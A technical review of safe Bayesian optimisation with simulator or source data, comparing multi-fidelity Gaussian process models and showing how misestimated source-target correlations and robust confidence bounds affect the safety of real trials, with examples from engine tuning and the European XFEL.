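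The autoregressive model works best when a simulator gets the shape of the safety function right but not its scale, and when there are enough target data to estimate the scale factor. A learner that starts in a small safe region may not have enough data. If the simulator's output hardly varies there, many scale factors fit equally well, since the residual can make up the difference. Their predictions may agree inside the region but diverge outside it. The original model uses one scale factor for all settings. Le Gratiet lets the factor vary with the setting and found this worthwhile for a hydrodynamic simulator, but this leaves more to estimate from the target data.

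### The hierarchical model

The hierarchical model avoids this estimate by fixing the scale factor at 1, so the target is the source plus a residual. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) uses this model to combine a simulator with experiments on a real robot. Its kernel is the sum of a simulator kernel and an error kernel, with a switch that turns the error kernel on only when both measurements come from the real robot. The simulator and the robot also have separate noise levels, since simulations are typically noiseless and real measurements are not.

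Tighineanu and colleagues show that, before any real trials, this model's prediction for the target is the source's prediction, and its variance is the source's remaining variance plus the variance of the residual.

Some methods use the source's prediction but ignore its uncertainty, because this takes less computing. Tighineanu and colleagues show the danger in an example where the source was measured only at settings below zero and the target at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Above zero, the source model was little better than a guess, but the simplified method treated its prediction as certain and produced error bars that were too narrow. In safe learning, this would make the safe set larger than the data justify.

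With the scale factor fixed at 1, source and target data must use the same units and scaling. The common practice of dividing each data set by its own standard deviation can violate this requirement. Suppose a simulator's temperatures are all exactly ten degrees too low, so the residual is constant. If the target data come from a small safe region where the temperature varies little, separate scaling will stretch them more than the source data, and the residual will no longer be constant.

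The model also can't ignore a useless source completely. As the residual's variance grows, the correlation falls towards zero but never reaches it. A correlation of 0.1, for example, requires a residual with a standard deviation about ten times that of the source. If the learner estimates this standard deviation correctly, it becomes very cautious, so a poor source slows learning but doesn't make it unsafe. If the learner underestimates it, its predictions stay too close to the source. An autoregressive model can ignore the source completely by setting the scale factor to zero.

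The hierarchical model is a good first choice when there are few target data and the source already has the right scale. On test functions with one source, Tighineanu and colleagues found that the two best and most consistent models were the hierarchical model and one that gives each source an adjustable weight. But when they tuned a machine-learning program, the weighted model did best and the hierarchical model did worse, perhaps because simple addition did not suit those data.

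### Coregionalisation

Coregionalisation treats source and target symmetrically. Each system counts as a task, and a task matrix **B** multiplies one shared kernel:

$$\operatorname{cov}\big(f_i(x), f_j(x')\big) = B_{ij}\,k(x,x')$$

Here i and j each stand for either the source or the target. The diagonal entries of **B** are the variances of the two tasks, and the off-diagonal entry is their covariance, so the correlation is

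$$\rho = \frac{B_{st}}{\sqrt{B_{ss}B_{tt}}}$$

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023) point out in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* that the model splits into two independent Gaussian processes if the off-diagonal entry of the task matrix is zero. The learner can then rely on target data alone. Their safety bounds account for uncertainty in the task matrix, and they consider it reasonable to assume that the correlation is positive.

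With two tasks, coregionalisation is a special case of the autoregressive model. If both variances are 1, the target equals ρ times the source plus a residual with the kernel (1 − ρ²)k, so the residual has the same length-scale as the source. In the example with the simulator and one real trial, coregionalisation with a correlation of 0.8 would give the bound of 0.06. It could not give 0.35, because it cannot represent a residual that changes more slowly than the source. If a simulator's error is nearly constant, coregionalisation will have to relearn that error at new settings.

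A more flexible version adds up several such products (Li and colleagues use two), each with its own task matrix and kernel. It includes the autoregressive and hierarchical models as special cases, but it has more parameters to fit. In tests by Tighineanu and colleagues, the most flexible models did worse than the simpler joint models, probably because they were hard to fit. On the 13-input engine data, the flexible version was overconfident about safety at first, which is a serious drawback for safe learning because the least target data are available at the start.

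Coregionalisation is most suitable when neither system is clearly a simplified version of the other and their outputs vary about equally fast, as might be true of two prototypes of the same machine. Coregionalisation also needs enough data from both systems to estimate the task matrix.

### When one scale factor is not enough

All three models assume that the target rises and falls in proportion to the source, apart from the residual. This can fail if, for instance, a simulator is accurate at low temperatures but leaves out an effect that sets in above a certain temperature. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process for Biomanufacturing Process Modeling with Small Data* (2022) describes a nonlinear model, published by Perdikaris and colleagues in 2017, that replaces the scale factor with another Gaussian process F:

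$$f_t(x) = F\big(f_s(x),\,x\big)$$

The relation between source and target can now be curved and differ from one setting to another. But predictions for the target are no longer normally distributed, according to *Overview of Gaussian process based multi-fidelity techniques with variable relationship between fidelities* (2020). A margin of two standard deviations therefore no longer guarantees a 97.7% chance of safety, even if the model is otherwise right.

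The usual method fits the source model first and then keeps it fixed, so target data can't improve it, as *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026) notes. The method also needs source data at the same settings as the target data, and *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* (2024) suggests deep Gaussian processes when those data are missing. Deep models can also fit all levels together, but they are harder to train. With 10 or 20 initial trials from one small region, a learner is unlikely to identify a curved relation between source and target, so nonlinear models make more sense once there are more target data.

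### The cost of large source sets

A joint model uses one covariance matrix for all source and target measurements. Fitting the model means trying many values for its length-scales and other parameters, and each attempt requires factorising the matrix again. The computing time for a factorisation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. With 500 source points and 220 target points, as at the end of the engine experiments, a factorisation therefore takes about 35 times as much work as with the target points alone.

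Le Gratiet shows that the autoregressive model can give exactly the same predictions with less computation if every setting used in the high-fidelity runs is also used in the low-fidelity runs. The large table then splits into one for each system. *Objective Bayesian Analysis of a Cokriging Model for Hierarchical Multifidelity Codes* (2019) likewise finds that fitting and predicting take no more computation than with separate models.

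For sources that do not meet this condition, Li and colleagues use the fact that source data stay the same while target data accumulate. Let **A** be the block of covariances among source measurements, **D** the block among target measurements and **C** the block between the two, with noise included in **A** and **D**. The standard method, Cholesky factorisation, writes the whole table as a lower triangular matrix **L** times its transpose. That matrix also has blocks:

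$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{A} & \mathbf{C}\\ \mathbf{C}^{\top} & \mathbf{D}\end{pmatrix}=\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^{\top},\qquad \mathbf{L}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{L}_s & \mathbf{0}\\ (\mathbf{L}_s^{-1}\mathbf{C})^{\top} & \mathbf{L}_t\end{pmatrix}$$

The block **L**ₛ depends only on **A**. The last block, **L**ₜ, is the factor of **D** − (**L**ₛ⁻¹**C**)ᵀ(**L**ₛ⁻¹**C**), which is the covariance of the target measurements given the source data. Their procedure has three steps.

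1. Fit the source's kernel and noise level to the source data alone, then fix them.
2. Factorise **A** once and store **L**ₛ.
3. Whenever new target data arrive, refit only the remaining parameters and recompute only the other blocks.

With N_s source points and N target points, the computation for each attempt falls from (N_s + N)³ to N_s²N + N_sN² + N³. For 500 source points and 220 target points, that is about a quarter of the original computation. The measured reduction was larger. The table gives how many seconds each method took to fit the output and safety models at the last refit.

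| Benchmark | Inputs | Source points | No source data | Hierarchical, source factorised once | Hierarchical, all parameters refitted | Flexible coregionalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 1 | 100 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 26.6 |
| Random functions | 2 | 250 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 39.3 | 203 |
| One engine, two conditions | 2 | 500 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 125 | 616 |
| Two engines | 13 | 500 | 10.5 | 18.5 | 503 | 4,358 |

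On the 13-input engine data, factorising the source block once made the hierarchical model 27 times faster. Part of the additional saving probably comes from fitting only about half as many parameters at each step, since the source parameters are fixed. With 100 source points and one input, the method saved almost no time.

Whether a method is practical on a test bench depends on these times. Refitting after each of 200 trials would take about an hour at 18.5 seconds per refit, and about ten days at 4,358 seconds. Earlier refits would be faster because they involve fewer target points, but the coregionalisation model would still delay the experiment. For the engine data, Li and colleagues refitted all the models only once every 50 trials.

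In tests by Tighineanu and colleagues, fixing the source parameters early did not noticeably reduce safety. On the random functions with two inputs, 2.6% of trials were unsafe with fixed source parameters and 4.8% when the model refitted all parameters. On the Hartmann function, 2.8% of trials were unsafe with either method. However, they point out that if the fixed source parameters are wrong, target data can no longer correct them. Engineers should therefore be cautious about fixing them when source data are scarce.

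The method is also limited in how much data it can handle. Li and colleagues worked with at most a few thousand points in total and say that tens of thousands may require approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of points. How best to choose these points during sequential learning is an open question. If the data come from a simulator, engineers can often avoid the problem by running it less.

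### Why the shortcut suits the hierarchical model

In the hierarchical model, the source block contains only the source kernel and the source noise. Source data alone can therefore determine both, and the target data are used to determine the residual kernel.

Coregionalisation does not divide so neatly. In the form that Li and colleagues use, each task matrix has a shared part and a private part. With a single kernel, the entries are

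$$B_{ss}=w_s^2+\kappa_s,\qquad B_{st}=w_s w_t,\qquad B_{tt}=w_t^2+\kappa_t$$

where the weights w describe what the tasks have in common and the κ values describe what is specific to each. Source data can reveal the sum w_s² + κ_s, but not how to divide it between the shared and private parts. If the sum is 1, a w_s of 1 with no private part fits the source data exactly as well as a w_s of 0.1 with a private part of 0.99. But the second choice limits the correlation between source and target to at most 0.1, whatever the target data show. If the learner fixed that value before the first real trial, it would lose nearly all the benefit of the source. Li and colleagues warn that fitting can become unstable for this reason, so they refit the whole coregionalisation model each time and accept the longer computing time.

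## Estimating how far the related data can be trusted

Every joint model has to estimate how closely the source and target are related, often from a handful of real trials. Underestimating this wastes source data, while overestimating it leads the learner to run risky trials that its model rates as almost certainly safe.

### Why overestimating is the dangerous error

Suppose again that the simulator returns exactly 1.5 at some setting, the threshold is 0, and there is no other data. A learner that assumes a task correlation ρ of 0.95 when the true value is 0.5 accepts this setting, although the real chance of a violation is about 19%. Under the learner's model, the threshold is 4.6 standard deviations below the predicted value, so the calculated chance of a violation is only about 3 in a million. Raising the confidence factor helps little, because the learner would accept the setting even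 with a factor of 4.

The next table extends the calculation. For each correlation the learner might believe, it gives the lowest simulator reading the learner would accept with a factor of 2 and the real chance that a setting with that reading is unsafe.

| Believed ρ | Lowest accepted reading | Chance of a violation if ρ is really 0.8 | Chance of a violation if ρ is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
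| 0.5 | 3.46 | under 0.001% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 2.3% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 19% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 35% | 43% |

Errors in the estimated correlation ρ matter most when it is close to 1, because the remaining uncertainty, √(1 − ρ²), shrinks fast there. It falls from 0.87 to 0.80 as ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but by more than half as ρ rises from 0.95 to 0.99. If the learner assumes a correlation of exactly 1, it treats the simulator as perfect and accepts every setting with a positive reading. For two correlated normal quantities with mean 0, the share of those settings that are unsafe is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is now the true correlation. That share is 20% if the true correlation is 0.8 and 50% if the two systems are unrelated.

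A learner that underestimates how far the source can be trusted needs more real trials, and it may ignore a simulator that correctly predicts a steep drop just beyond the safe set. But in the worst case it does roughly as well as a learner without a source.

### Copies that the model fails to recognise

Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* that the standard coregionalisation model misestimates the correlation even when the source is just the target multiplied by a constant and shifted. This should be the easiest case for a joint model, and the true correlation is exactly 1. In one example, the source was 1.7 times the target minus 4. With five target points and four source points, the model estimated a correlation of 0.88, and its predictions for the target moved in the wrong direction.

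They trace the failure to two causes, one of which is scaling. The model has to put two data sets on a common scale before it can compare them, and it has to estimate that scale from the same few measurements. The usual method subtracts each data set's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With N roughly normal measurements, the relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2N), or 35% for four measurements and 20% for twelve.

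Safe learning makes this worse, because the target data come only from safe settings. Suppose a simulator is a perfect copy of an engine. The simulator data cover the whole range, with safety values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, while the engine has been run only at safe settings, with values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At a setting where both return 1.0, the scaled value is 0.71 for the simulator and −0.45 for the engine, so the model is fitted to a disagreement that does not exist. Scaling also moves the engine's safety threshold from 0 to −4.9. If the model then assumes a prior standard deviation of 1, even a margin of 3 standard deviations lets every untested setting count as safe. Engineers can avoid this by setting the scale from physical knowledge or from the simulator, instead of from a few safe trials.

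Hvarfner and colleagues also give a formula in which scaling errors change the estimated correlation by about 1/√(2N) in relative terms, but their proof is weak. Dividing the source by the wrong number changes its standard deviation and its covariance with the target by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the correlation. They reach this cancellation and then put the error back in without deriving it. The formula also implies that a true correlation of 1 would be estimated above 1 half the time, which is impossible. The experiment is better evidence, but a wrongly estimated offset is a more plausible explanation for its result than a scaling error. In that example the error was at least on the cautious side.

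### How much a few trials can reveal

The other cause is a lack of information, and it can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose that the scaling is perfect, that source and target have been measured at the same N settings, and that only ρ is unknown. Each pair of independent, noiseless measurements then carries a fixed amount of information about ρ, (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)². Adding up N pairs and inverting the sum gives a floor on the variance of any unbiased estimate:

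$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat\rho]\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N(1+\rho^2)}$$

For ρ = 0.8 and N = 4, the numerator is 0.36², or 0.130, and the denominator is 4 × 1.64, or 6.56. The variance is therefore at least 0.020, and the standard error at least 0.14. The same calculation for other cases gives these minimum standard errors:

| True ρ | 4 pairs | 10 pairs | 25 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
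| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The standard errors in the bottom row apply only if the true correlation is 0.95. A learner that estimates 0.95 from four pairs can't conclude from that row that the estimate is good to within a few hundredths, because the true correlation may be lower. If it is 0.5, the standard error is 0.34, and an estimate of 0.95 is only 1.3 standard errors too high.

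Real learners do worse than the floor. Noise reduces the information in each pair, as does measuring source and target at different settings. Trials close together also repeat much of the same information. Hvarfner and colleagues show that the effective number of pairs is at most, up to a constant, the width of the sampled region in length-scales raised to the power of the number of inputs. With one input and an initial safe set two length-scales wide, ten trials give roughly as much information about the correlation as two well-separated pairs. A safe learner is therefore least able to judge its source at the start, when it relies on the source most.

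One of their experiments shows how large the errors can get. The target was a standard test function with one input. They made two sources by adding random smooth errors to it, chosen so that each source had a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. The model had five target points and four points from each source. In a run they call representative, it estimated the correlations as +1.00 and −0.95. Many pairs of correlations fitted the data almost equally well, so small changes in the sampled points could change the best fit a lot. Over 25 runs, wrong signs and estimates of 1 or −1 were common.

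The experiment had no safety limit, but its consequences are easy to work out for a safe learner that uses each source alone. With a correlation estimate of +1.00, the learner would accept every setting with a positive simulated value, and about one in five of those would be unsafe. With an estimate of −0.95, it would predict real values with the opposite sign to the simulated ones, so a simulated value of −1.5 would give a prediction of +1.43. The learner would then run the trial, although at a true correlation of 0.8 the setting has a 98% chance of being unsafe.

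### Three remedies, and what they do for safety

Hvarfner and colleagues recommend three changes, none of them new:

- Fit a separate mean and scale for each system along with the rest of the model, instead of fixing them beforehand.
- Forbid negative correlations, since hardly anyone would knowingly choose a source that moves against the target.
- Run some target trials at settings where source data already exist.

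They tested the first two on five mathematical functions, using scaled and shifted copies of each function as sources, with 12 measurements per source. On most of the functions, the standard joint model, which used one mean for all the data, did worse than a learner that used only the target data. With separate means and scales, the joint model matched that learner on the easier functions but still did worse on the harder ones, even though the sources were copies of the target.

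The results were better for tuning neural networks on seven data sets. Each target was a statistical model fitted to real results, and its sources were again scaled and shifted copies. The improved models beat the target-only learner on average rank, even when an unrelated source replaced one of the two good ones. When the only source was negatively correlated with the target, the version restricted to non-negative correlations was the most robust. On three other tuning problems, where the sources were not simple copies, the improved models were among the stronger methods, but none was best throughout.

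For the third remedy, they varied how many of the eight target trials took place at source settings. Each source had eight points and a true correlation of 0.8. Each row covers ten runs.

| Function | Target trials at source settings | Mean estimate of ρ | Runs with a wrong sign | Runs with all estimates within 0.2 of the truth | Runs stuck at 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 0 | 0.11 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
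| Ackley, 5 inputs | 4 | 0.47 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 8 | 0.62 | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 0 | 0.15 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 4 | 0.43 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 8 | 0.49 | 30% | 50% | 10% |

Sharing settings clearly improved the estimates, though they were still poor in many runs. It did not consistently help find the best setting, perhaps because the trials covered a narrower range.

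Separate means and scales for each source also work in safe learning, as long as the few safe trials do not determine the scale on their own. Forbidding negative correlations stops the learner from inferring that settings that do well in simulation will do badly on the real system, but it does not stop the learner from overestimating the correlation. When Hvarfner and colleagues added an unrelated source, the model that allowed both signs gave widely spread estimates of the correlation, while the model that forbade negative values gave estimates clustered near 0 and +1. A safe learner with an estimate near +1 would trust a useless source completely, and half of the settings it accepted because of that source could be unsafe.

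A target trial can use a source setting only if that setting is already in the safe set. Simulating the settings of past real trials avoids this problem, but the resulting pairs of simulated and real results still all come from the safe region. They may show that the simulator is accurate there but reveal little about its accuracy near the safety limit.

### A bound that covers every plausible correlation

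A learner can also stop relying on a single estimate. Lübsen and colleagues treat the task matrix **B**, which contains the correlation, as unknown and require the safety bound to hold for all of its plausible values. They adapted the idea from *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), which does the same for kernel parameters such as the length-scale when there is only one system. The two methods can be combined. Each round of their algorithm works like this:

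1. Start from a prior distribution over task matrices. One parameter of this prior sets whether it favours high or low correlations.
2. Use the data collected so far to draw a large sample of task matrices, in proportion to how plausible each one is.
3. Choose a set of matrices that contains a share 1 − δ of the plausibility, and choose one matrix **B**′ from it for making predictions.
4. Increase the confidence factor until the bound based on **B**′ covers every matrix in the set.
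5. Pick the next trial from the settings that pass the wider bound.

The new confidence factor is

$$\bar\beta^{1/2}=\gamma\,\max_{\mathbf{B}}\beta^{1/2}(\mathbf{B})+\lambda\,\frac{2\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}{\sigma_n}$$

where the maximum runs over the matrices in the set, **y** is the column of all source and target measurements, ‖**y**‖ is its length and σₙ is the noise level. The number γ² is the largest eigenvalue of **B**′⁻¹**B** for any **B** in the set, and it allows for the uncertainty being larger than **B**′ implies. The number λ² is the largest eigenvalue of **B**⁻¹**B**′, and its term allows for the prediction itself being wrong. If the ordinary bound fails with probability ε, the new one holds at all settings together with a probability of at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε).

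With one source, one target and variances of 1, comparing a correlation b with the correlation b′ used for prediction gives the eigenvalues (1 + b)/(1 + b′) and (1 − b)/(1 − b′). If the plausible correlations run from 0.5 to 0.95 and the learner predicts with 0.8, γ² is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so the usual factor of 2 grows to 3.16. The lowest acceptable simulator reading rises from 1.50 to 2.37. If the true correlation is 0.5, a setting with that reading has an 8.5% chance of being unsafe, down from 19% at the old limit but still well above the intended 2.3%. The remaining risk arises because assuming 0.8 makes the prediction too high.

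The second term is meant to cover this, but it is very large. Here λ² is 0.2/0.05, or 4. With a noise level of 0.1 and a single reading of 1.5, the term is 2 × 2 × 1.5/0.1, or 60, and it grows as data accumulate. A learner that subtracts more than 60 standard deviations will hardly ever accept a new setting.

In this example, a learner could get most of the protection by predicting with the lowest plausible correlation, 0.5, because the prediction is then already cautious and γ is only 1.14. This shortcut works for a single positive reading. With many readings, a low correlation can also cause the learner to miss a warning in the source data, so the shortcut cannot replace the full bound in general.

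### Tests on a laser timing system

Lübsen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser more than 3 km long. Its lasers and accelerator parts must stay synchronised extremely precisely, and controllers correct the timing errors. The task was to find controller gains that minimise the timing error without ever letting it exceed a limit.

The main system, which stood in for the real one, was also simulated, using the original model of the disturbances. Two sources used altered versions of that model, with parameters off by up to 10% in either direction in the main comparison. Each round evaluated the main system once and the sources 15 times. With two lasers, the algorithm found the best gains at every error level tested, though it needed more evaluations when the errors were larger. With five lasers and errors of up to 10%, it found better gains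 than two safe methods that used no source data, and it needed fewer evaluations of the main system. Sampling the task matrices doubled the computing time per round, which matters little if each real trial is expensive.

However, the test did not use the bound they had proved. They set λ to zero to avoid an overly cautious result, arguing that their proof protects all the systems while only the main one has to be safe. They also fixed β at 4, a factor of 2 before widening, and chose the other parameters so that a learner without sources would be safe. Dropping the λ term may well be reasonable in practice, but errors in the prediction affect the main system too, as the 8.5% example shows. The results therefore support the algorithm's speed more than its guarantee, especially since they include no count of violations.

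Lübsen and Eichler (2025), in *An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, filled in a part that the earlier proof took for granted, namely how the ordinary factor β^(1/2) depends on the task matrix. They derive one version for fixed but unknown functions and another for functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process. For fixed functions and N measurements, the factor is

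$$\beta^{1/2}=\lambda H+\sqrt{N+2\sqrt{N\ln(1/\delta)}+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where H is the combined norm of the underlying functions, which the engineer must know, δ is the accepted failure probability, and λ² is now the largest eigenvalue of **B**′⁻¹. With one source and variances of 1, λ is 1/√(1 − ρ), so it rises from 1.4 at a correlation of 0.5 to 4.5 at 0.95. The learner can use any task matrix it likes, but pays for a high correlation with a larger factor. For a single exact source reading, multiplying λ by the uncertainty √(1 − ρ²) gives √(1 + ρ). This part of the safety margin therefore gets slightly wider as the assumed correlation rises, so an overconfident learner gains nothing from it.

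The second part of the formula grows with the amount of data. With δ = 0.05 it is 11.9 for 100 measurements and 24 for 500, far above the usual 2 or 3. The version for random functions avoids this growth by dividing the settings into a grid of M cells and using √(2 ln(M/δ)), plus an allowance for settings between grid points. For 10,000 cells, the square root is 4.9. The learner again builds a set of plausible task matrices and allows for the worst of them.

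Both versions exclude negative correlations. The version for fixed functions also covers only the current round, though Lübsen and Eichler say it is easy to extend to a whole run. They report much faster learning in numerical experiments on two test functions and a controller tuning problem.

A test on the real European XFEL followed in 2025. In *Sub-FS Reference Timing*, Schütte (2025) presented unpublished results from a timing signal sent over more than 7 km of the facility's synchronisation system, which had eight adjustable gains. Manual rules of thumb had reduced the timing error to about 1.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), and multi-task Bayesian optimisation, run by Lübsen, halved it to 0.75. The model of the system predicted the measured timing noise accurately, so it was a high-fidelity source. Schütte does not report any violations or say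 whether the run used the robust bound. The result shows that a joint model can tune real hardware well with a good simulator, but it is not yet evidence that the bound keeps real trials safe.

### When source and target are unrelated

Negative transfer occurs when learning on the target goes worse with a source than without it. The cases where the standard model does worse than a target-only learner are a clear example. How much harm an unrelated source can do depends on the joint model.

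Suppose the source and target are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Their difference, the residual, then has a variance of 2. If the hierarchical model estimates this correctly, its prediction at a new setting has a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 1 for a learner that has no source. It accepts only settings with source readings above 2.83. About 0.2% of settings meet this threshold, and half of those are unsafe. But if the model estimates from a few similar trials that the residual's standard deviation is only 0.5, it accepts readings above 1.0. This covers 16% of settings, and half of them are still unsafe.

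With few trials, the autoregressive model may not estimate the scale factor of zero that would drop an unrelated source. Four independent pairs from unrelated systems can easily give a factor of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. This does limited harm if the model also estimates a large residual, but if the estimated residual is too small, the safe set will be too large.

In the simplest form of coregionalisation, both systems share one length-scale, so an unrelated source can influence the target even if the model correctly estimates a correlation of zero. If there are 500 source points and 10 target points, the source largely determines that length-scale. An unrelated source that varies more smoothly than the target will make the length-scale too long, and the safe set will expand too fast. Giving each system its own kernel would solve this problem, but the learner would have to fit the target's length-scale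 to very few points.

Several signs can alert engineers to a bad source before it causes damage:

- The estimated correlation is close to 1 or −1 after only a few trials, or changes sharply each time the learner refits the model.
- Very different correlations fit about equally well. As a rough test, if fixing ρ at 0.5 lowers the logarithm of the likelihood by less than 2, the data cannot rule out 0.5.
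- The estimated residual varies more than the source does.
- Real measurements keep falling on the low side of the predictions, even if none has crossed the threshold yet.
- A model fitted to target data alone predicts the next real trial better than the joint model does.

The last check is the most direct, and it is quick to run because the target-only model is fitted to only a few dozen points. If that model keeps performing better, the learner can switch to it. None of these checks covers a separate safe region that has no target trials yet. Hvarfner and colleagues say there is no principled rule yet for refusing a source when there are too few data. Until there is one, engineers have to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop using the source.

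## Choosing the next real trial

The estimated correlation influences each real trial in two ways. It affects which settings the learner may try and how much each of them could still teach it. Li and colleagues combine the two in a procedure called safe transfer active learning. It follows the usual safe learning loop, but fits joint models of source and target instead of models of the target alone. In each round, the learner forms the safe set from a fixed list of candidates (5,000 in the synthetic tests), using a confidence factor of 2. It then scores each candidate in the safe set by the sum of the entropies of all the predictions:

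$$a(x)=\sum_{g}\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_g^2(x)\big)$$

The learner runs the candidate with the highest score on the target, removes it from the list and refits the models.

The sum includes the output and every safety function g, so the learner also looks for trials that help it map the safe region. Adding the logarithms ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the uncertainties. Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.5 in the output and 0.1 in the safety value, and another has 0.3 in both. The products are 0.05 and 0.09, so the learner runs the second, although the first would teach it more about the output. Changing the units of one quantity multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

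Source data make the learner jump between regions instead of expanding outwards gradually. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a setting close to a past real trial had an uncertainty of 0.33, while a setting far from all real trials had 0.6. If the simulator's reading at a distant setting is at least 1.5, that setting enters the safe set and scores higher than every setting near the first trial. The rule also favours the edge of the safe set, where uncertainty is usually highest and a wrong safety rating most likely.

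### Results on synthetic problems

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on mathematical functions with several separate safe regions. The learner's initial target points all came from the largest safe region that source and target shared. A region counted as found once a trial landed in it. The table gives the average number of regions found and the share of trials that were unsafe.

| Model | One input: regions | One input: unsafe | Two inputs: regions | Two inputs: unsafe | Branin: regions | Branin: unsafe |
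|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.29 | 4.2% | 1 | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical, source parameters fixed | 1.79 | 1.4% | 2.77 | 2.6% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Hierarchical, all parameters refitted | 1.78 | 2.1% | 3.00 | 4.8% | 2 | 0.0% |
| Flexible coregionalisation | 1.78 | 1.6% | 2.68 | 3.1% | 2 | 0.7% |
| Parameters learned from the source and frozen | 1.22 | 2.5% | 1.07 | 9.5% | 1 | 0.0% |

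Every unsafe trial in the table used a setting that the model had marked as safe. Between 35% and 65% of each space was unsafe, so all the models did far better than random picks. Li and colleagues also tracked the share of the candidate list that was unsafe but inside the safe set. They describe it as small for the joint models and comparable to the target-only learner's share.

On the two-input functions, the target-only learner found an average of 1.29 regions, so it sometimes left its first region, presumably where the unsafe gap was narrow. The frozen model rarely found a second region on these functions.

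Li and colleagues chose their problems in a way that favours transfer. Their method of generating the random functions made the source and target as likely to move in opposite directions as together. But they kept only the problems in which each safe region of the target overlapped with one in the source, and in which at least two of these overlaps each covered more than 5% of the space. This filter improves the region counts more than the safety figures, because a source could pass it and still be wrong about the unsafe gap between two regions.

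They did not apply this filter to a fourth function, Hartmann, which has three inputs. There the target-only learner eventually covered the whole safe area too, but it needed more trials than the joint models did. The source again favored the joint models, because its constants differed from the target's by less than 7%.

### When the goal is the best setting

Engineers can instead search for the best setting by keeping the joint model and the safe set and replacing the entropy score with SafeOpt's rule. This rule considers two groups of settings, both defined by the confidence bounds.

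A setting is a possible optimum if the upper bound on its performance is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. A setting is a possible expander if a trial there could certify new settings as safe. The original algorithm checks this with a known limit on steepness. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* instead adds an imaginary measurement at the setting, equal to the upper bound on its safety value, and checks whether any new settings would then qualify as safe.

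The first example in this report, which has one past trial with a safety value of 1.5, shows how the check works. A setting at a distance of 1.0 length-scales has a lower bound of −0.69, so it is outside the safe set. If a trial at 0.6 returned its upper bound of 2.36, the distant setting's lower bound would rise to 1.82, so 0.6 is a possible expander. The same check at 0.3 gives 1.18, so 0.3 is also a possible expander. But if each trial returned its predicted value, the one at 0.6 would raise the bound to 0.34 and the one at 0.3 only to −0.04. The check is optimistic because it assumes that each trial returns its upper bound, so some possible expanders will not enlarge the safe set.

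From the two groups together, the learner runs the setting with the widest confidence interval. Take four safe settings and a factor of 2:

| Setting | Predicted performance | Uncertainty | Confidence interval | Possible optimum | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.8 to 1.2 | yes | no |
| B | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.3 to 1.1 | yes | no |
| C | 0.0 | 0.35 | −0.7 to 0.7 | no | no |
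| D | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.5 to 0.7 | no | yes |

SafeOpt runs D next and, if that trial certifies no new safe settings, then runs B. It ignores C because C's upper bound of 0.7 is below A's lower bound of 0.8 and a trial there cannot enlarge the safe set. An active learner that scored only performance would run C because it is the most uncertain setting. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the search continues until the learner can find no new safe settings or no improvement is possible.

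A learner needs both groups. Sui and colleagues found that one that ignores expanders can get stuck. A learner that only expands is inefficient because it keeps sampling near the border and reducing the uncertainty there even after the safe set has stopped growing, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains.

Source data can shorten the list of possible optima before any real trial, which saves work if the correlation is right. Suppose performance is scaled like the safety values and the simulator returns −1.0 at some setting. The upper bound on real performance there is −0.33 if the estimated correlation is 0.95, and 1.23 if it is 0.5. If another setting has a lower bound of 0.5, the learner drops that simulated setting from the list under the first estimate but keeps it under the second. Overestimating the correlation can make the learner miss the best setting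 as well as run unsafe trials.

### Estimating steepness from the model

SafeOpt's original safety rule starts from a setting x already in the safe set, with a lower bound l(x) on its safety value. If the safety function can fall by at most L per unit of distance d, a setting x′ is safe when l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ T, where T is the safety threshold. Engineers rarely know L, so SafeSlope, an algorithm by Lau and colleagues, uses the Gaussian process to estimate how steep the safety function is between neighbouring grid points.

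The difference between the values at two neighbouring settings is also normally distributed under the model. Its mean is μ(x′) − μ(x), and its standard deviation σ_Δ follows from the two variances and the covariance. Lau and colleagues take the largest change that the confidence interval allows, in either direction. Written for a safety value that must stay above T, their condition is

$$l(x)-\big|\mu(x')-\mu(x)\big|-\beta_m^{1/2}\,\sigma_\Delta\;\ge\;T$$

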